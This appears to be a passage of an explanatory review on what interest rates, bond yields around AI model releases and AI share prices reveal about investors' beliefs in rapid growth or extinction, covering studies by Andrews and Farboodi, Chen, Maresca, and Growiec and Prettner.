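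Betting on extinction is much harder, because nobody can collect afterwards. Someone who expects it can only borrow and spend the money now, expecting not to have to repay it. Banks limit how much people can borrow, and a few thousand convinced pessimists wouldn't noticeably change the world's supply of savings. Market rates mostly reflect the beliefs of people and institutions with a lot of money, so experts could be very worried about extinction without affecting rates. Expectations of growth can also be slow to affect interest rates. In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin explained why Silicon Valley's growth forecasts were still not showing up in them.

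Rates also move for other reasons, such as ageing populations and longer retirements. In the paper's regressions, changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues reply that a shock as large as transformative AI should outweigh all other influences. This is reasonable if investors are nearly certain it is coming. But a one-in-ten chance would add only about 0.3 points in the earlier example, which an ageing population could easily hide.

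Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on what the growth consists of. If AI only produces more of today's goods, each extra dollar will soon be worth little. But if it invents things people badly want, such as cures for their diseases, they may be eager to have money in the future and keep saving for it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, as could a strong concern with keeping up with others, since nobody gets ahead when everyone becomes richer. Neither would weaken the effect of expected extinction on interest rates. On this view, low rates are better evidence against a widespread belief in imminent extinction than against a belief in rapid growth.

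### Bond yields when new models appear

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) study how interest rates changed when news about AI arrived, rather than the level of rates. The first version covered 15 model releases. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. For each date, they measure changes in US government bond yields over a window of 15 or 30 trading days on either side. They then repeat the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often other news would produce changes as large.

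Yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so a drop of 0.1 points raises the price of a bond that pays out in 20 years by about 2%. (MIT Sloan's summary of the study incorrectly says that bond prices fell.) Much of the change came in the two or three weeks before a release, when some outside experts already had access to the models.

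After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time with the 15-day window and 13% of the time with the 30-day window. The result is stronger for the 17 releases around which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier, and yields did not change significantly around the 13 releases where they moved it later. This is suggestive evidence from a small sample, and leaving out certain sets of two or three dates makes the effect statistically insignificant.

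If good news about AI made investors expect either faster growth or extinction, yields should have risen. They fell, and taken literally, the Euler equation implies that investors' beliefs moved the opposite way. With γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme event by 0.098 points. An extreme event here means either extinction or such abundance that money loses its value.

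Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 percentage points of growth or 2.93 percentage points of yearly probability. The second figure is hard to believe, because the probability can't fall by 2.93 points unless it starts at least that high. Investors in 2022 would have had to believe there was a nearly 60% chance of an extreme event within 30 years, and then lowered their estimate as AI improved.

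The relative prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds are further evidence that this can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move their prices in the same proportion. But long-term ordinary bonds rose relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

### Growth that goes to other people

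The simplest way to reconcile falling yields with good news about AI is to drop the assumption that everyone shares in the growth. The g in the Euler equation is the consumption growth of the people who buy bonds. If the economy grows by 10% a year but bond buyers' consumption shrinks by 1%, then with γ = 2 and ρ = 1% they will lend at −1%, whereas people who shared fully in the growth would demand 21%.

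In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss two other explanations. AI may enrich wealthy people, who save a larger share of what they gain, increasing the supply of lending. Or faster growth may improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, the cost of insuring against an American default should have changed around the releases, but it showed no clear pattern. None of the explanations accounts for why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases were still mildly good news, because forecasters' estimates of the chance of human-level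 AI by 2040 rose slightly, on average, around them.

A 2026 study by Daniel Björkegren finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The difference would fit Maresca's explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

These results weaken the 2023 inference considerably, because interest rates can stay low if many investors expect AI to transform the economy but fear that the gains will go to others. Large technology firms' investment in AI implies that they expect rapid growth but are very unsure of it, according to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*.

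### What people would want to own

Stock prices might seem a more natural place to look for beliefs about AI, but they are harder to interpret. If a company's dividends grow as fast as consumption, its shares are worth this many times the current dividend:

1/(r − g) = 1/(ρ + m + (γ − 1)g)

With γ = 2, ρ = 1% and growth of 2%, the multiple is 33. It falls to 20 if people expect a 2% extinction hazard. It falls to 9 if they expect 10% growth, because the higher interest rate outweighs the higher dividends. With γ below 1, faster growth would raise the multiple. AI companies can still have much higher multiples if their dividends grow faster than the economy.

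*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) argues that AI share prices may also be high because people buy the shares as insurance. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the model and wrote the preface, and AI agents generated almost all the rest of the paper.

In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share. The household's consumption falls to 75% of its previous level (0.5 × 1.5). With γ = 4, an extra dollar becomes 3.2 times as valuable to the household. AI companies' dividends also rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay more after a singularity, when the household needs the money more.

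| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Investors may pay a premium for AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. Extinction risk reduces this premium because the insurance is worthless if nobody survives to claim it. A high price for AI shares could therefore reflect fear of lost livelihoods, but not fear of extinction. The evidence for this is weak so far. Andrews and Farboodi find that the S&P 500 and the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia moved around model releases much as they did on random dates.

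The same fear affects the interest rate on safe bonds. With Chen's numbers, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity that everyone survives lowers the real rate by about 2 percentage points, while a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by 1 point. The two effects cancel if a singularity has about a 68% chance of being fatal. An unchanged interest rate could mean that investors don't expect a singularity, or that they fear it could leave them poor or kill them.

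Ordinary investors can't buy enough of this insurance. Founders and early investors hold much of the equity in AI companies, some of the companies that will matter most may not exist yet, and workers can't sell their future wages in exchange for shares. If people could trade all of these things, most of the premium on AI shares would disappear.

Governments could provide the missing insurance through taxes and transfers. In Chen's example, a singularity multiplies output by ten but halves the household's consumption. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even with more than a quarter of the revenue wasted. This works only if the government can tax the owners, and Growiec and Prettner doubt that it could after an AI takeover.

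The paper also claims that households without this insurance may rationally block AI even when its expected benefits are large. Chen warns in the preface that the formal result is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. The paper's utility function lacks Jones's constant ū, so it counts extinction as an improvement. This doesn't affect the share prices, which depend only on the value of an extra dollar to people who are alive.

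### Why extinction risk makes people impatient

People can insure themselves against their own deaths in one way that doesn't require a market, which is to have children. Growiec and Prettner build *The Paradox of Doom* on this difference between death and extinction. Suppose that humanity survives each year with probability 1 − m and, if it does, each person survives with probability 1 − q. With no other reason to discount the future, a selfish person's expected utility is

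Σ (1 − m)^t (1 − q)^t u(c_t)

A selfish person doesn't care which of the two risks is fatal, and discounts at roughly m + q. For someone who cares equally about every member of a family, what matters is how many of them will be alive. If the birth rate is b, the family's size is multiplied by (1 + b)(1 − q) each year, and expected utility becomes

Σ (1 − m)^t [(1 + b)(1 − q)]^t u(c_t)

If births exactly replace deaths, the expression in square brackets equals 1, leaving only (1 − m)^t. Ordinary mortality then no longer matters, because heirs will consume what a dead person saved, but extinction still matters in full because it kills the heirs too. Growiec and Prettner also consider a purely genetic motive. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so births make up for only part of the loss, and ordinary mortality still adds to the discount rate.

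News of a greater extinction risk therefore has the largest effect on the people who care most about their descendants. Suppose q is 1% and the perceived extinction hazard rises from 0.1% to 1.1% a year. The selfish person's discount rate roughly doubles, from 1.1% to 2.1%. The family's discount rate rises elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the value it places on a steady future falls from 1,000 years of today's utility to 91 years. If people do discount the future as this family does, the studies of AIDS and Huntington's disease may understate how much a belief in extinction would reduce saving.

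Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger could be counterproductive, because it makes people more impatient, and impatient people invest less in anything whose benefits come later, including safety. But in Jones's model of safety spending, a higher risk usually justifies spending more on safety.

The two results differ because they make different assumptions about what the spending achieves and how long the danger lasts. The next table shows the benefit of three measures against a permanent hazard, in years of today's utility, with a discount rate of 3% before adding the hazard.

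| Yearly hazard | Value of the future | Gain from cutting the hazard by 1 point | Gain from halving it | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| 2% | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 29.0 |

Growiec and Prettner argue that a measure that removes a fixed amount of risk is less worthwhile when the risk is greater, whereas one that removes the risk entirely is more worthwhile. A measure that halves the risk becomes more valuable as the risk rises to about 4% a year, then less valuable as it rises further. In Jones's model, spending removes a proportion of the risk and the risk lasts for only one period, so its size doesn't affect the value of survivors' future. It is then natural to spend more when the risk is greater.

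Growiec and Prettner make an exception for cases where people believe that a measure would succeed in lowering the risk. But nobody would pay for a safety measure without believing that it might work, so the exception covers most of the decisions that matter. Their argument applies best to dangers that people can't reduce. If AI adds 1% a year to the hazard and nothing else threatens humanity, removing the danger from AI is worth 8.3 years of utility. If other dangers add an unavoidable 5% a year, removing it is worth only 1.4 years. In Martin and Pindyck's model of lost output, by contrast, an unavoidable second catastrophe makes averting the first worth more.

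Growiec and Prettner suggest persuading people that particular measures would work, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities or funding certain kinds of safety research. They also favour binding international agreements, which would commit governments to long-term safety even if their citizens became less patient.
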